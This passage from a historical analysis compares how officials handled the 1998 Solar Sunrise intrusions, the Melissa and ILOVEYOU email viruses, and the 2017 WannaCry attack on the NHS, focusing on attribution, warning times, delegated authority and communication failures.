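Emirnet, which the National Security Archive describes as one of the only internet gateways into Iraq, alarmed people because the United States was already in a confrontation with Iraq. In January the Iraqi government had declared three sites off limits to United Nations weapons inspectors, and by 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. The intruders were in systems that the military needed for the deployment. Together, these facts suggested that Iraq was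 trying to disrupt the build-up. But the logs had supplied only the address, which could not show that anyone in Iraq had used Emirnet. The trail also ran through Germany, France, Taiwan and Israel. The coach lived in Israel, but an Israeli address did not fit the crisis that officials had in mind.

Officials below the top level were still considering several explanations. On 9 February the FBI (1998) told all its field offices that the motive was unknown. It passed on speculation that a Dutch group was playing an online game of capture the flag, and the concern about a link to the Gulf. The next day's memo recorded "grave concern" because some connections led to the Middle East, but added that most came from the United States. Navy investigators had a possible suspect in Florida, according to the FBI's *Infiltration of Military Computer Systems* (1998).

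Some of this was public by 13 February, when Richard Lardner and Pamela Hess published a trade report, which Bent (1998) forwarded to a mailing list in *DoD hacks up in Feb98*. Defense officials had told the reporters that the machine in the Emirates was a "waypoint" and that they did not hold the Emirates responsible. Tony Valletta, the acting assistant secretary for command and communications, said at a conference that week that the department might be overreacting to normal hacker activity.

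The Iraq theory was also hard to disprove because people could fit other leads into it. According to the same report, NSA specialists thought the "language" of the attacks pointed to Dutch hackers. But Dutch hackers had allegedly stolen American secrets during the 1991 Gulf War and offered them to Iraq, so a Dutch culprit would not have ruled out Iraqi involvement.

### What Hamre and Clinton heard

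There is little evidence of what the president was told. According to The Irish Times, which does not name its source, Hamre warned Clinton at an early stage that the break-ins could be the opening of a real cyber war and that Iraq might be behind it. If that wording is accurate, Hamre presented both the cyber war and Iraq's involvement as possibilities, and there is no sign that anyone gave Clinton a probability. The papers in the Clinton Library's *Cyber Warfare and Iraq* do not settle the question, because they date from the air strikes of December 1998.

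Hamre's own view is better documented. On a tour of allied capitals in March, he said officials had worried at first about a link to the Gulf. "After about the first week, we became convinced that it was probably hackers," he told Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, though an overseas element had kept them from being sure. He knew by then how the case had ended, and may have remembered becoming confident sooner than he did. On 18 February, the FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998) still described "major concerns" at the Defense Department about the scale and timing of the intrusions. The two statements are compatible, since officials could think hackers were the most likely explanation and still worry a great deal about the alternative.

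The best evidence is what Hamre told reporters on 25 February, before the public knew who was behind the break-ins. In the Department of Defense's transcript, *DoD News Briefing* (1998), he called the attacks systematic and moderately sophisticated. He said somebody had told him they might be a hackers' game, but he had no personal knowledge of that and it was too early to tell. Asked about Iraq, he said the department saw no evidence of a tie. He passed on expert advice carefully, attributing the theory to others without overstating its certainty. But he may have known more than he said, because agents searched the suspects' homes that same day and he declined to discuss who was responsible, citing the active investigation.

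The 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs describes a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case, terrorists or criminals as possible but unsupported by intelligence, and hackers as the most likely explanation. This is a reasonable format for advisers to copy because it separates the most dangerous explanation from the most probable one. But the briefing is weak evidence of what leaders heard in February 1998, because it was written after the teenagers had been identified.

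Later versions are less careful. In his speech that October, Clarke said that "for several days it was believed" that Iraq was waging information warfare to cripple the American build-up. He also wrongly described the Californians as 14-year-olds in San Francisco. Clarke worked in the White House and may have been describing the mood there accurately. Still, the FBI memos and Hamre's own statements show that people feared an Iraqi attack, not that the government concluded one had happened. The president heard about the suspicion before investigators could say who the intruders were. Telling him was reasonable because he was weighing air strikes on Iraq, but there was a danger that he might take the suspicion for a finding and count the break-ins as one more reason to order the strikes.

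The responses on record were all defensive. The Pentagon set up a crisis action team and a 24-hour watch, patched vulnerable machines, sent emergency teams to the worst-hit sites, and planned for losing part of the network. Neither the briefing nor Hamre's public remarks mention a proposal to retaliate against Iraq or to hold back the deployment.

Investigators chose to let the intruders carry on while they traced them. They quietly kept the intruders out of new sites and steered them towards machines they had already broken into, where they could download worthless files. This would have been reckless if the intruders had been destroying data.

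### Tracing by court order

Investigators needed a court order to trace an intruder back beyond the nearest internet provider, and these intruders had connected through many providers. The investigators sought nine orders, according to The Irish Times. In a paper reproduced by the National Security Archive, the FBI reminded them that each application had to give specific facts showing why the records mattered to a criminal case. Getting evidence from willing organizations could also be slow. Harvard handed over system records on 13 February, but 11 days later the FBI was still collecting the consent it needed from every user to copy the university's computers in full. As late as 6 March, lawyers at the telephone company GTE were insisting on a subpoena even though a contact there wanted to help, according to the FBI (1998).

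The law required the Air Force to display a notice on a machine before monitoring its traffic. One intruder saw such a notice and copied it into an online chat with another intruder, and the break-ins continued.

The clue that led to California was in the Air Force's logs by the evening of 4 February. According to an agent's statement released by the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (2015), the intruder had moved a file of captured passwords from a machine at Andrews Air Force Base to an address at Sonic, a Californian internet provider. Sonic's owner told agents that only one dial-up connection had been active at the time, and that he knew who was using it. The statement does not date this conversation. According to the FBI's *CITA Matters* (1998), the bureau's San Francisco office was already monitoring by 18 February, and headquarters told it to start surveillance of the subjects.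 The next day Sonic recorded about six hours of online chat. A court-ordered wiretap then helped agents get the search warrant for 25 February. Investigators therefore spent some of the three weeks finding the intruders and some gathering evidence that a court would accept.

Other security staff followed a different clue to Israel. Because the intruders patched each machine after breaking into it, they kept downloading the same file from an archive at the University of North Carolina. The archive's records showed that two computers at Netvision, an Israeli provider, had downloaded it on 3 February. An administrator at Netvision found that someone had broken into both and traced the attack to a local school, where a student admitted giving his account to someone he had met in an online chat room. Administrators did much of this work by asking one another for information, and it got closer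 to the truth than the address in the Emirates had.

The legal delay probably did not protect leaders from a wrong response, since nobody is known to have proposed one that it could have stopped. It did prevent anyone from quickly presenting the president with a culprit. But if Hamre remembered correctly, he decided after about a week that hackers were the most likely explanation. At that point the FBI was still telling field offices which orders to apply for, so the orders can hardly have changed his mind. The delay also prolonged the mistaken suspicion of Iraq, because a faster trace would have led to Cloverdale, California.

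Leaders had time because the intruders destroyed nothing. If the intruders had wiped logistics records in the first week, leaders would have faced pressure to respond while the Iraq theory was strongest and the trace had barely begun, and a court order would not have stopped a president from guessing who was responsible.

The law also affected what the White House could learn from the FBI. In March the National Security Council asked for the facts of the case. Justice Department rules required the answer to go through the Attorney General and the White House Counsel because the case was a pending criminal investigation. The FBI's covering memorandum, *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998), is dated 20 March, and the Attorney General approved it on 30 March, by which time nothing urgent depended on it. The council had received briefings in February without this wait, but the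 FBI's memo of 10 February does not record who gave them or what they contained.

### The FBI's new centre

Michael Vatis, the first director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, wrote in a 2023 email to the National Security Archive that the investigation had "proved the value" of letting one body coordinate the work, which he said had brought the case to a quick conclusion. The centre was based at the FBI and brought together staff from several agencies to warn of attacks on vital systems and investigate them. By his account, the Justice Department and the FBI set it up in February 1998, while the break-ins were happening. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reports that Attorney General Janet Reno announced it late that month. A presidential directive gave it formal authority in May.

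The FBI's files support him only in part. Memos from the time bear the name of the centre's smaller predecessor, the Computer Investigations and Infrastructure Threat Assessment Center. The FBI's *Multiple Intrusions into DOD facilities* (1998) shows that on 9 February, six days after the Air Force's first notice, the predecessor's staff were still asking to open a headquarters case to coordinate the work. The next day, headquarters and the Washington field office each thought the other should examine the computer evidence. Coordination then improved, with field offices reporting daily under a single case. The searches began 22 days after the first notice, which was quick for a trail that crossed several countries and needed so many court orders.

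The Air Force deserves some of the credit, though, because the lead to Sonic came from its logs and a conversation between its agents and the owner. Vatis was also judging his own organisation after 25 years. He is more convincing when he argues that no single agency could handle detection, warning, investigation and response, so one body needed the power to coordinate the rest. By October 1999 the centre had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies, but it could not order a general to disconnect a base.

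### A commander for the networks

The Joint Chiefs' briefing concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. Hamre said, "Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise." The briefing found that the Pentagon still had no effective warning system, too few tools to detect intrusions and an organisation that could not react well. Legal questions remained open, and it was still difficult to work out what an attack was and who was behind it. Players in simulated AI crises have the same difficulty. The briefing added that better detection "forces new choices" and that high-level interest increases the pressure for a quick response. Both are reasons to decide who is in charge before the next incident.

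Several organisations were candidates for the job. The services' operations deputies wanted to expand an existing information warfare centre in Texas, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Another candidate was the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), whose predecessor had closed the mail bridges in 1988. According to the official history by JTF-GNO, a later form of the task force, DISA had the technical staff and a 24-hour operations centre, but it was outside the chain of command and had little influence over commanders. A major combatant command could also have taken the job, but choosing one would have taken time.

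On 23 July 1998 the Joint Chiefs settled on a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, located at DISA. Its commander would report through the Joint Chiefs to the Secretary of Defense and also serve as DISA's deputy head, so one officer would have military authority and could call on the agency's engineers. Campbell got the post. He credited Hamre's backing with getting the services to accept the plan.

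The services had argued over how much the task force's commander could order. The draft plan gave the task force automatic authority over the systems of any unit that went to the second level of INFOCON, a new network alert scale. The Navy resisted this because an outsider changing a unit's networks during an attack could complicate the unit's other work. It also objected that Air Force officers would hold both top posts. A separate dispute over how to fit criminal investigators into the task force lasted until the autumn. The Secretary of Defense approved the charter on 4 December, and the task force began work on 30 December with a round-the-clock watch. The email viruses of 1999 and 2000 soon tested how quickly the watch could issue warnings.

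Bryan, still in Hawaii, thought one of the task force's most useful early products was a list of definitions. Until then, people at different commands had used different words for the same intrusion. After the task force published its categories, a "category-one, root-level attempt" meant the same thing to everyone. He remembered this as 1998, but given when the task force started, it must have been 1999.

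## The Melissa and ILOVEYOU viruses, 1999 to 2000

Melissa, an email virus, began to spread on Friday 26 March 1999, twelve weeks after the Pentagon's new network task force started work. ILOVEYOU followed on Thursday 4 May 2000. Both arrived as email attachments, usually from someone the recipient knew, and used Microsoft's Outlook mail program to forward themselves. The same organisation had to warn the same commands both times, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

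Larry Frank, the Army colonel who directed the task force's operations, remembered a huge improvement. At the Atlantic Council panel in 2012, he said that warning the military commands, services and agencies about Melissa had taken 48 hours, which he called horrible. With ILOVEYOU, he said, the watch needed only 18 minutes from its first notice of trouble to understand the virus well enough to convene a warning call. Records from the time also point to an improvement, but a much smaller one.

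### Melissa

Melissa was hidden in a Word document. When somebody opened the document, the virus mailed itself to the first 50 names in that person's address book, and enough copies could overload a mail server. The Pentagon's computer emergency team, the technical arm of the task force, began receiving calls early on Friday evening. Captain Freddie Rosas, who ran the team's daily operations, wrote in IAnewsletter (1999) that the reports conflicted for the first half hour. Some callers thought a hacker had broken in, and others knew only that their machines were slow. The team exchanged information with the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, realized that the virus was spreading across the country, and alerted commands and agencies by telephone and in writing.

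By seven on Saturday morning, all the military services had posted bulletins on their websites. That afternoon, the task force sent commanders, services and agencies the Pentagon's first "immediate" message about computer security, according to Nextgov's *'Melissa' tests DOD procedures* (1999). Messages with that label have to arrive within 30 minutes.

The formal warning therefore took less than a day. Frank said at the time, in Air Force News' *Task force takes DOD lead to stop computer virus* (1999), that advisories had gone out around the world by seven on Saturday. His staff worked all weekend to reach people before they came back to work on Monday, and he may later have remembered the whole weekend as the time the warning took. He also misdated both viruses by about a month, another reason to be careful with his figures.

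The weekend made the task much easier because few people were at their desks to open the attachment. "We were lucky it wasn't very damaging," Frank said that summer in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999).

### New procedures and common terms

By Frank's account, the task force made two changes before the next outbreak. It arranged to hold conference calls on the red switch network, a secure military telephone system, so that one officer could warn all the commands at once. It also wrote down its procedures, so a watch officer no longer had to work out whom to call, and in what order, in the middle of a crisis. GAO's *Information Security* (2001) dates the written procedures to 15 November 1999 and cites them as the source for the deputy secretary of defense's goal of sharing information about significant incidents within four hours.

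The task force also had more people by then. *Computer Network Defense Update to the Defense Science Board* (Campbell, 2000), a briefing from January 2000, listed 24 authorised posts but 35 staff.

Another change was the shared classification of incidents that James Bryan had welcomed at Pacific Command. If each term had one meaning, an officer could act on a report without first asking the sender what it meant. But agreement was less complete than Bryan remembered, and in March 2001 GAO found that the services still differed significantly in how they classified and reported incidents. The Army and Navy reported probes, in which an outsider gathers technical details that could help in a later attack. The Air Force saw thousands of probes a day and did not report them, because it considered them harmless until an attack followed. Someone comparing the services' reports without knowing this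 could have thought the Air Force was attracting much less attention from hackers.

### The morning of 4 May 2000

ILOVEYOU was harder to respond to than Melissa. It mailed itself to every address it found and overwrote picture and music files. It spread through Asia and Europe while it was night in Washington, then arrived there on a working day. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million copies by 10 May, compared with 750,000 messages during the whole Melissa episode.

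Two weeks after the outbreak, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office gave a Senate subcommittee a timeline of the warnings. Most of the entries below come from his testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000). The entries for Army Forces Command (FORSCOM), based in Georgia, come from its *"ILOVEYOU" Virus Lessons Learned Report*, and the nine o'clock warning comes from Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert* (2000). FedCIRC was the body that alerted civilian agencies. All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

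| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | A financial industry group warned its members |
| 05:45 | An industry contact told the FBI's infrastructure protection centre |
| 06:40 | One of the military services told the task force that the virus had hit the Defense Department |
| 06:45 | Army Forces Command saw its first sign of trouble |
| About 07:40 | The task force began notifying defence organisations one by one |
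| 07:45 | The FBI's centre told FedCIRC |
| 07:55 | Army Forces Command's mail server was overloaded |
| 08:00 | FedCIRC began alerting agencies by phone and fax |
| By 09:00 | The task force sent a worldwide warning |
| 10:45 | Army Forces Command raised its alert level |
| 11:00 | The FBI's centre posted a short alert on its website |
| 12:53 | The Pentagon's emergency team issued an advisory |
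| 15:55 | The Army's formal vulnerability alert went out by email |

Frank's 18 minutes do not fit this timeline. Counting from 6:40, his conference call would have started at 6:58, when by Brock's account the task force still had most of an hour of analysis left. Brock also told the senators that the Defense Department had no teleconferencing capability, and that having to call each organisation separately had slowed the warning. This contradicts Frank's memory of a conference call. Major Perry Noius, a spokesman for US Space Command, which had overseen the task force since October 1999, told Nextgov that it took about an hour and a half to work out what the virus was, and he had no obvious reason to make his own command look slow.

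Frank's recollection may differ from the accounts from May 2000 because his call went only to the most senior commands while the staff phoned everyone else individually, or because the task force acquired the conference line after ILOVEYOU and he later combined the two in memory. No record settles which version is right, but the accounts from May 2000 are better evidence than a memory twelve years old. They suggest that the time from first notice to a department-wide warning fell from roughly 20 hours for Melissa to a little over two for ILOVEYOU. That is still a large improvement, and it met the four-hour goal. Written procedures probably helped, but so would a larger staff and the experience of Melissa.

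### When the warning arrived

Even if the task force held a call at 6:58, the news did not reach everyone who needed it. At Army Forces Command, the first sign of trouble was a message from Fort Stewart that users at two other bases had opened the attachment. By 7:55 the virus was working through an address list of 50,000 people. Technicians shut down the mail server before the virus got past the letter D, though they had received no official word of what it was. The command's security staff heard about the virus on local radio while driving to work, then found an alert on the website of the Army's emergency team.

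The command later found that no information about the virus had come through its operations channels, which normally carry orders and urgent reports to commanders. Its bases had learned of the threat from their own users, CNN, telephone calls and military websites, including the task force's. The Army distributed security alerts mainly through an email list, so people who had shut down their mail servers could not receive them. The formal alert went out nearly four hours after technicians had tested a fix and begun restoring email.

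Civilian agencies did no better. Of the 20 that Brock's staff contacted, 12 first learned of the virus from their own users and only two from FedCIRC. FedCIRC depended on a server controlled by its parent agency, the General Services Administration, which had shut down its systems. Some agencies blocked any message containing the virus's name, including warnings about it. NASA had backup channels but rarely tested them.

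The FBI's centre, by contrast, lost two hours seeking confirmation. After the industry contact called at 5:45, its staff found only one reference to the virus in public sources. They had some reason to hesitate, because antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them relatively harmless. Brock said the centre wanted to be sure the threat was real before it put anything out, according to Nextgov's *Cybersentries assailed again* (2000). At 7:40, two Defense Department sources confirmed that the virus was already spreading through military systems.

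Experts disagreed afterwards about whether waiting had been right. FedCIRC's director, Dave Jarrell, told Nextgov that the worst enemy was "a panic response", since cutting a connection does harm of its own. Ben Venzke, who produced threat intelligence for a private company, replied that even five minutes "makes a real difference when everybody is arriving at work". Jarrell's argument is a good reason not to shut down a network over a rumour, but a much weaker reason not to tell people at 5:45 that an unconfirmed report described a dangerous attachment and that they should leave it alone, because a false alarm would only have made a few people open their mail late.

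### The complaint from Space Command

A colonel on Space Command's operations staff had been pressing Frank about response times for months, and wanted the task force to meet missile-warning standards. After ILOVEYOU he telephoned to say "not fast enough". Frank asked what the missile standard was, and the colonel said 30 minutes. Frank replied that the colonel's command apparently thought 18 minutes was too slow for a computer virus but 30 minutes was fast enough for a nuclear missile. By his account, he never heard about response times again.

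The Atlantic Council audience laughed at the story, but one member corrected it. The missile-warning messages had numbers such as 20, 30 and 50, which stood for seconds after the missile rose above the atmosphere. A standard of 30 minutes would have been useless, because a missile launched from most parts of the Soviet Union would have landed in about 26 minutes. Frank's 18 minutes was very slow compared with the real standard of seconds.

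Frank was still right to object to the comparison with missile warning. A missile-warning system detects one kind of event, and everyone who receives the warning already knows what it means. The task force had to find out what each new virus did before it could tell anyone how to stop it, and the calls about Melissa had been contradictory for half an hour. With dozens of new viruses a day, requiring a warning within seconds would have produced so many false alarms that commanders would have stopped listening. Jason Healey, who chaired the panel, thought virus and nuclear warnings used the same kind of call, so an officer picking up the phone could not tell which he was about to hear.

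Harry Raduege, who took over the Defense Information Systems Agency a month after ILOVEYOU, had another explanation for the complaint. On the morning of the outbreak he was at Vandenberg, in California, when someone told him to come to the network operations centre, where he learned that the virus had reached the East Coast. He telephoned John Campbell, the task force's commander, because General Eberhart, the head of Space Command, did not know about it. Raduege thought Eberhart's lack of information was the real breakdown. If he was right, a faster call to the other commands would not have satisfied Space Command, because its own commander would still not have known about the virus.

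### Telling a leader and waiting for one

Space Command already had rules specifying when the task force had to wait for Eberhart's decision and when it only had to inform him. U.S. Space Command's *Concept of Operations (CONOPS) for Computer Network Defense (CND)* (1999) required his decision before the task force could change the alert level for the whole Defense Department or take a step that would hurt other commands' operations. If an intruder had entered a classified network, or an incident was disrupting military operations, senior officers had to be told as soon as practical, but nobody had to wait for their answer. Routine incidents went into a twice-weekly report. The task force's commander could order most defensive measures on his own authority.

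Under these rules Eberhart's command should have heard about ILOVEYOU early, because the virus disrupted email across the department and reached some classified mail systems. Raduege remembered the failure to tell Eberhart as a gap in the procedures. The gap may have been only in the last step, since the watch officer could have called Space Command's operations centre, as the rules required, without anybody there passing the news to Eberhart.

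Eberhart's ignorance of the outbreak did not have to delay the warning, because the task force could issue one without him. It mattered more for the alert level, which the Secretary of Defense had authorised him to approve, because he could not start on that decision until he learned of the outbreak. According to GAO, the department took several hours to recommend a level. In the meantime, each command chose its own. Some changed very little, while others cut off all email and lost touch with news of the attack. GAO attributed this to poor communication and to guidance that did not cover viruses, not to Eberhart's absence.

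Strategic Command, headed by Admiral Ellis, absorbed Space Command in 2002. A speaker at the Atlantic Council, whom the transcript does not identify, recalled Ellis telling the task force's commander that he was the first commander in the chain to know of an incident and had "complete authority on my behalf to make decisions". By then there were so many incidents that asking permission took too long. This pre-delegated authority went further than what Space Command had written in 1999. The speaker did not say whether Ellis also delegated the decisions Eberhart had kept for himself.

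Under an arrangement like this, the task force can act and report at the same time, so a missed phone call no longer delays the defence. The leader still needs the report because he may have to reverse the action, explain it to his own superiors or deal with effects the task force cannot see.

The authority also has to go to someone who understands the incident. On the morning of the ILOVEYOU outbreak, seven of the nine regional commanders immediately shut down their email servers, which a Pentagon spokeswoman said should have been "a last resort". Technicians at the Federal Emergency Management Agency took a milder step. They knew the infected message was about 15 kilobytes, so at 8:32 they limited all messages to 10 kilobytes, which kept the virus out and let short emails through.

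## WannaCry in the English health service, 2017

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin to unlock them. It began to spread on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017 and, by Europol's count, infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run England's hospitals, ambulances and community health services, although nobody had aimed it at the NHS.

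The worm got in through a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. The US National Security Agency had built a tool to exploit the flaw, and somebody had leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March. The worm could spread without anyone opening an attachment, although many people assumed at first that it came by email.

Two official accounts describe the response. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), first published in October 2017, draws on interviews with national officials and visits to four trusts. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) uses reports collected from local organisations. William Smart was the chief information officer of two of the national bodies he was reviewing and had spent the weekend of the attack helping a London trust, so he knew the events well but was not a neutral judge of them.

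### Alerts without a reply

Each trust looked after its own security. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, emailed security alerts to trusts and could advise them to install a patch, but it could not order them to.

NHS Digital sent alerts about this flaw in March and April. The auditors date them to 17 March and 28 April, and Smart to 16 March and 25 April. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's acting chief executive, explained the April difference to his board. According to Digital Health News, he said a notice went up on a secure website on 25 April and a bulletin went to more than 10,000 IT staff on 28 April. Smart adds that the 25 April notice followed a tip from the telecoms company BT about a specific threat. If both men are right, most IT staff heard three days after the notice went up and two weeks before the attack.

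Nobody at the centre knew what the recipients had done with the alert, because the Department of Health had no formal way to check. The department did have reason to worry, since NHS Digital had carried out voluntary security inspections at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed. NHS Digital found afterwards that trusts with weak security tended not to act on its advice.

Trusts also had a legitimate reason to delay patching. More than half of local organisations told Smart's review that they had put off patches because installing them meant taking clinical systems out of service. Smart, who had previously run IT at a London hospital with more than 10,000 computers and devices, told MPs that an update could have unexpected effects on systems that doctors were using. An IT manager could not choose alone between a planned interruption and a possible attack. That decision needed somebody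 with authority over both the wards and the computers, and an alert to IT staff did not necessarily reach that person.

Shaw was less convincing on this subject before MPs in February 2018. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he called WannaCry a "zero-day attack". That term normally means an attack on a flaw that has no patch, but a patch for this flaw had been released two months before the attack.

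### Friday 12 May and the following week

Most of the entries below come from the National Audit Office. The entries on the first report to the department, the 16:55 advice and the Health Secretary's briefing come from Smart's review. Those about the worm's web address come from *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) by Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who wrote as MalwareTech. All times are British Summer Time.

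| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Fri 12 May, about 09:00 | Infected computers around the world began looking up a web address written into the worm |
| Late morning | The first trusts reported problems |
| Just after 13:00 | NHS Digital told the Department of Health about attacks on four trusts |
| 13:06 | NHS England's emergency team received its first notification |
| Between 14:30 and 18:23 | Hutchins registered the web address, which stopped the worm from locking more computers |
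| 16:00 | NHS England declared a major incident, with 16 trusts reporting attacks |
| 16:55 | NHS Digital issued the first national advice |
| 17:00 | NHS England took part in a briefing for the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt |
| Soon after 18:23 | Hutchins learned what registering the address had done |
| 18:45 | NHS England took the lead in the response |
| Sat 13 May | The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired the government's emergency committee, COBR |
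| Sun 14 May | NHS Digital issued guidance on patching; by evening 3,486 GP practices had installed the patches |
| Mon 15 May | Tom Bossert, the US president's homeland security adviser, briefed the press |
| Tue 16 May | Two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere |
| Fri 19 May, 17:30 | NHS England declared the incident over |

Officials declared a major incident three hours after the first reports. Chris Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs that "we could have been slicker", but later in the same hearing called NHS England's decision "very swift indeed". Both views have some merit. At one o'clock only four trusts had reported attacks, and ransomware at a single hospital was not unusual. But at about 2:30 Hutchins saw posts about NHS systems across the country on a threat-sharing platform run by the government's National Cyber Security Centre.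 He concluded that the attack was big because so many places had gone down at once. The department was already consulting the same centre, so officials could probably have reached his conclusion an hour or so before they declared the incident.

The declaration did not settle who was in charge. The department led on cyber security, while NHS England, which oversees local health services, led on emergencies such as train crashes. Smart describes NHS England as coordinating from 16:00, but the auditors say it decided to do so at 18:45, and its own chief executive, Simon Stevens, told MPs the same. In the meantime, hospital staff reported attacks to NHS England, NHS Digital or the local police. Several national bodies then asked trusts for the same information, taking up the time of people trying to fix computers.

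The department had written a plan that assigned these roles but had never tested it with local organisations. Smart told MPs that this was "purely timing", because tests were due when WannaCry struck. Digital Health News' *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017) reports that Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, blamed the department's failure to agree a plan with the local NHS for a response that "came too late in the day".

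### Four hours of silence

NHS Digital first heard of the attack around lunchtime but told the health service nothing until 16:55, because its staff wanted the first message to describe the flaw and the remedy. At the end of May, Shaw defended the delay, saying it was "paramount to have clear, substantiated evidence" before communicating. Two weeks later, in Digital Health News' *NHS Digital on cyber-attack* (2017), he accepted that the centre should provide "better communications earlier". By September the organisation had stopped defending the delay, and Chris Flynn, who ran its security operations, said "we got that wrong" in Digital Health News' *NHS Digital’s WannaCry response was “let down” by poor comms* (2017).

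Shaw was reasonably concerned about technical instructions, which could have broken systems that the worm had not touched. But, as with ILOVEYOU in 2000, that was no reason to hold back a plain warning. At two o'clock, NHS Digital could have told trusts that several of them were under attack and when it would next contact them.

IT managers who were told nothing had to find information themselves. Tracey Scotter, who ran IT at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals, was under pressure from colleagues to explain what WannaCry was and what would happen next. "We got our answers from the BBC website," she said. Her trust was not infected. Many other trusts had already started cutting their connections.

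### The trusts that disconnected themselves

The National Audit Office divides the 80 disrupted trusts into two groups. The worm infected 34 and locked staff out of their computers. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, though a few of them had infected machines and had not told NHS England. Outside the trusts, the worm infected 595 GP practices and eight other organisations.

The 46 trusts were disrupted for several reasons. Some shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice had not come in time. Some disconnected from N3, the private network that linked every NHS site in England. Others did neither, but shared records or test results with an infected trust that had switched off its systems. The lack of timely central advice contributed to the disruption at some of these trusts, but the auditors do not say how many belong in each group.

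Patients at these trusts still received care, but staff wrote notes on paper, and some could not get test results. Across the whole health service, NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Five trusts, all infected, had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. At one of their hospitals, in Stevenage, staff took an 80-year-old man out of an MRI scanner ten minutes into a scan for prostate cancer. No trust reported that the attack had harmed a patient. Nobody worked out how many cancellations came from infection and how many from disconnecting as a precaution.

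Disconnecting was often a sensible choice on Friday afternoon. The worm did spread across N3, and some hospital networks had no internal barriers, so one infected machine could reach all the rest. A trust that had installed the patch everywhere was safe without disconnecting, but many managers could not be sure that theirs had. Smart's review states that none of the 80 affected organisations had installed the patch, but the evidence it cites covers only the infected ones, so some of the trusts that disconnected may already have been safe.

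Switching off email was harder to justify, because the worm did not spread through NHSmail, the national email system. But people who thought it arrived in an attachment would naturally switch off email first. NHS Digital could have corrected them. "We didn't tell people specifically that NHS Mail was safe," Flynn said. A trust that knew how the worm spread could have blocked file-sharing traffic from outside and left everything else running, much as the Federal Emergency Management Agency had kept delivering short emails in 2000.

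Disconnecting also had a drawback that nobody could have known about on Friday afternoon. The worm checked its built-in web address before locking a computer and stopped if the address responded. Once Hutchins had registered the address, this check protected connected hospitals, but not a hospital that had cut itself off from the internet with the worm already inside.

In Yorkshire and Humber, managers told all staff on Friday afternoon to power down every device. That at least stopped the worm from running. Five per cent of GP surgeries there had problems, compared with 8 per cent infected in England as a whole. The difference is small, and better patching or a later start to the outbreak could explain it.

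The least defensible decision was to stay disconnected without arranging another way to hear from the centre. NHS Digital issued about 12 advisories over the weekend, but some organisations received none because they had, in Flynn's words, "pulled the drawbridge up". People had made the same mistake in 1988, but this time the centre shared the blame because it had left organisations to decide alone and then sent its advice over the connections they had cut.

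### Telephones and WhatsApp

Because email was unreliable, NHS Improvement, which supervised trusts, phoned their chief executives. Hospital staff used their own mobile phones and shared information on WhatsApp, and some trusts used social media. National bodies and trusts told the auditors that WhatsApp had worked well, although it was not an official channel.

The improvised channels worked better for people who already had each other's numbers. GPs were hard to reach outside working hours, and NHS England did not always know which company looked after a surgery's computers. Shaw summed up the problem as "So who do you write to in the NHS?" He told MPs that some months before the attack the centre did not have a list of every trust's chief information officer.

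The formal emergency system had contacts in every trust, and Wormald insisted that it had worked as designed. But its contacts were emergency planners, who knew how to move patients between hospitals, while the people deciding whether to disconnect were in the IT department. The emergency system was good at helping hospitals keep treating patients. NHS England's *Cyber attack* (2017), a statement from that weekend, reports that most of the 47 infected organisations had found ways to do so and that seven had asked for extra help.

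### The kill switch

Hutchins obtained a copy of the worm that afternoon, ran it on a test machine and saw it look up a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address at once to track the worm, not to stop it. Criminals often use such addresses to control infected computers, so the owner of one can count the victims, and Hutchins had registered several thousand others in the previous year. After registering the address, he spent much of the afternoon keeping his servers running under the load.

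At about 18:23 Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to a different address. Five minutes later the employee told him that registering the address had set off the encryption, which would have meant that Hutchins had locked everyone's files. Another researcher, Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins ran the worm with the address reachable and then with it blocked. It locked the files only when the address was blocked, so Huss was right.

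For a few minutes, a competent analyst believed the code did the opposite of what it actually did. An adviser who had immediately passed this reading to a minister would have reported that a British researcher had made the attack worse. A quick test settled the matter, and it was worth waiting for the result.

According to official accounts, the kill switch stopped the worm on Friday evening, but that is when people understood what the switch did. Hutchins's account suggests he registered the address earlier, possibly before NHS Digital sent its first advice. The timing may explain why 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes the worm reached those regions first, before the address was live.

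MPs thought the NHS had been lucky, and officials partly agreed. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was always going to register the address, since researchers do this routinely. Wormald similarly told the committee that many people were looking for a remedy, so finding one took "some science as well as some luck". Somebody would probably have stopped this version of the worm, but not necessarily on the first day. Shaw conceded that it could have happened "an hour later or a day later". The attackers could also have released a new version without the check, as Hutchins warned the next morning, so hospitals still had to install the patch.

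### What ministers heard and said

Hunt was briefed four hours after the first reports reached his department. Neither official account records what he was told or whether he was asked to decide anything. NHS England had already declared the incident and NHS Digital had published its advice. Neither step required his permission, so the timing of his briefing probably did not delay the response.

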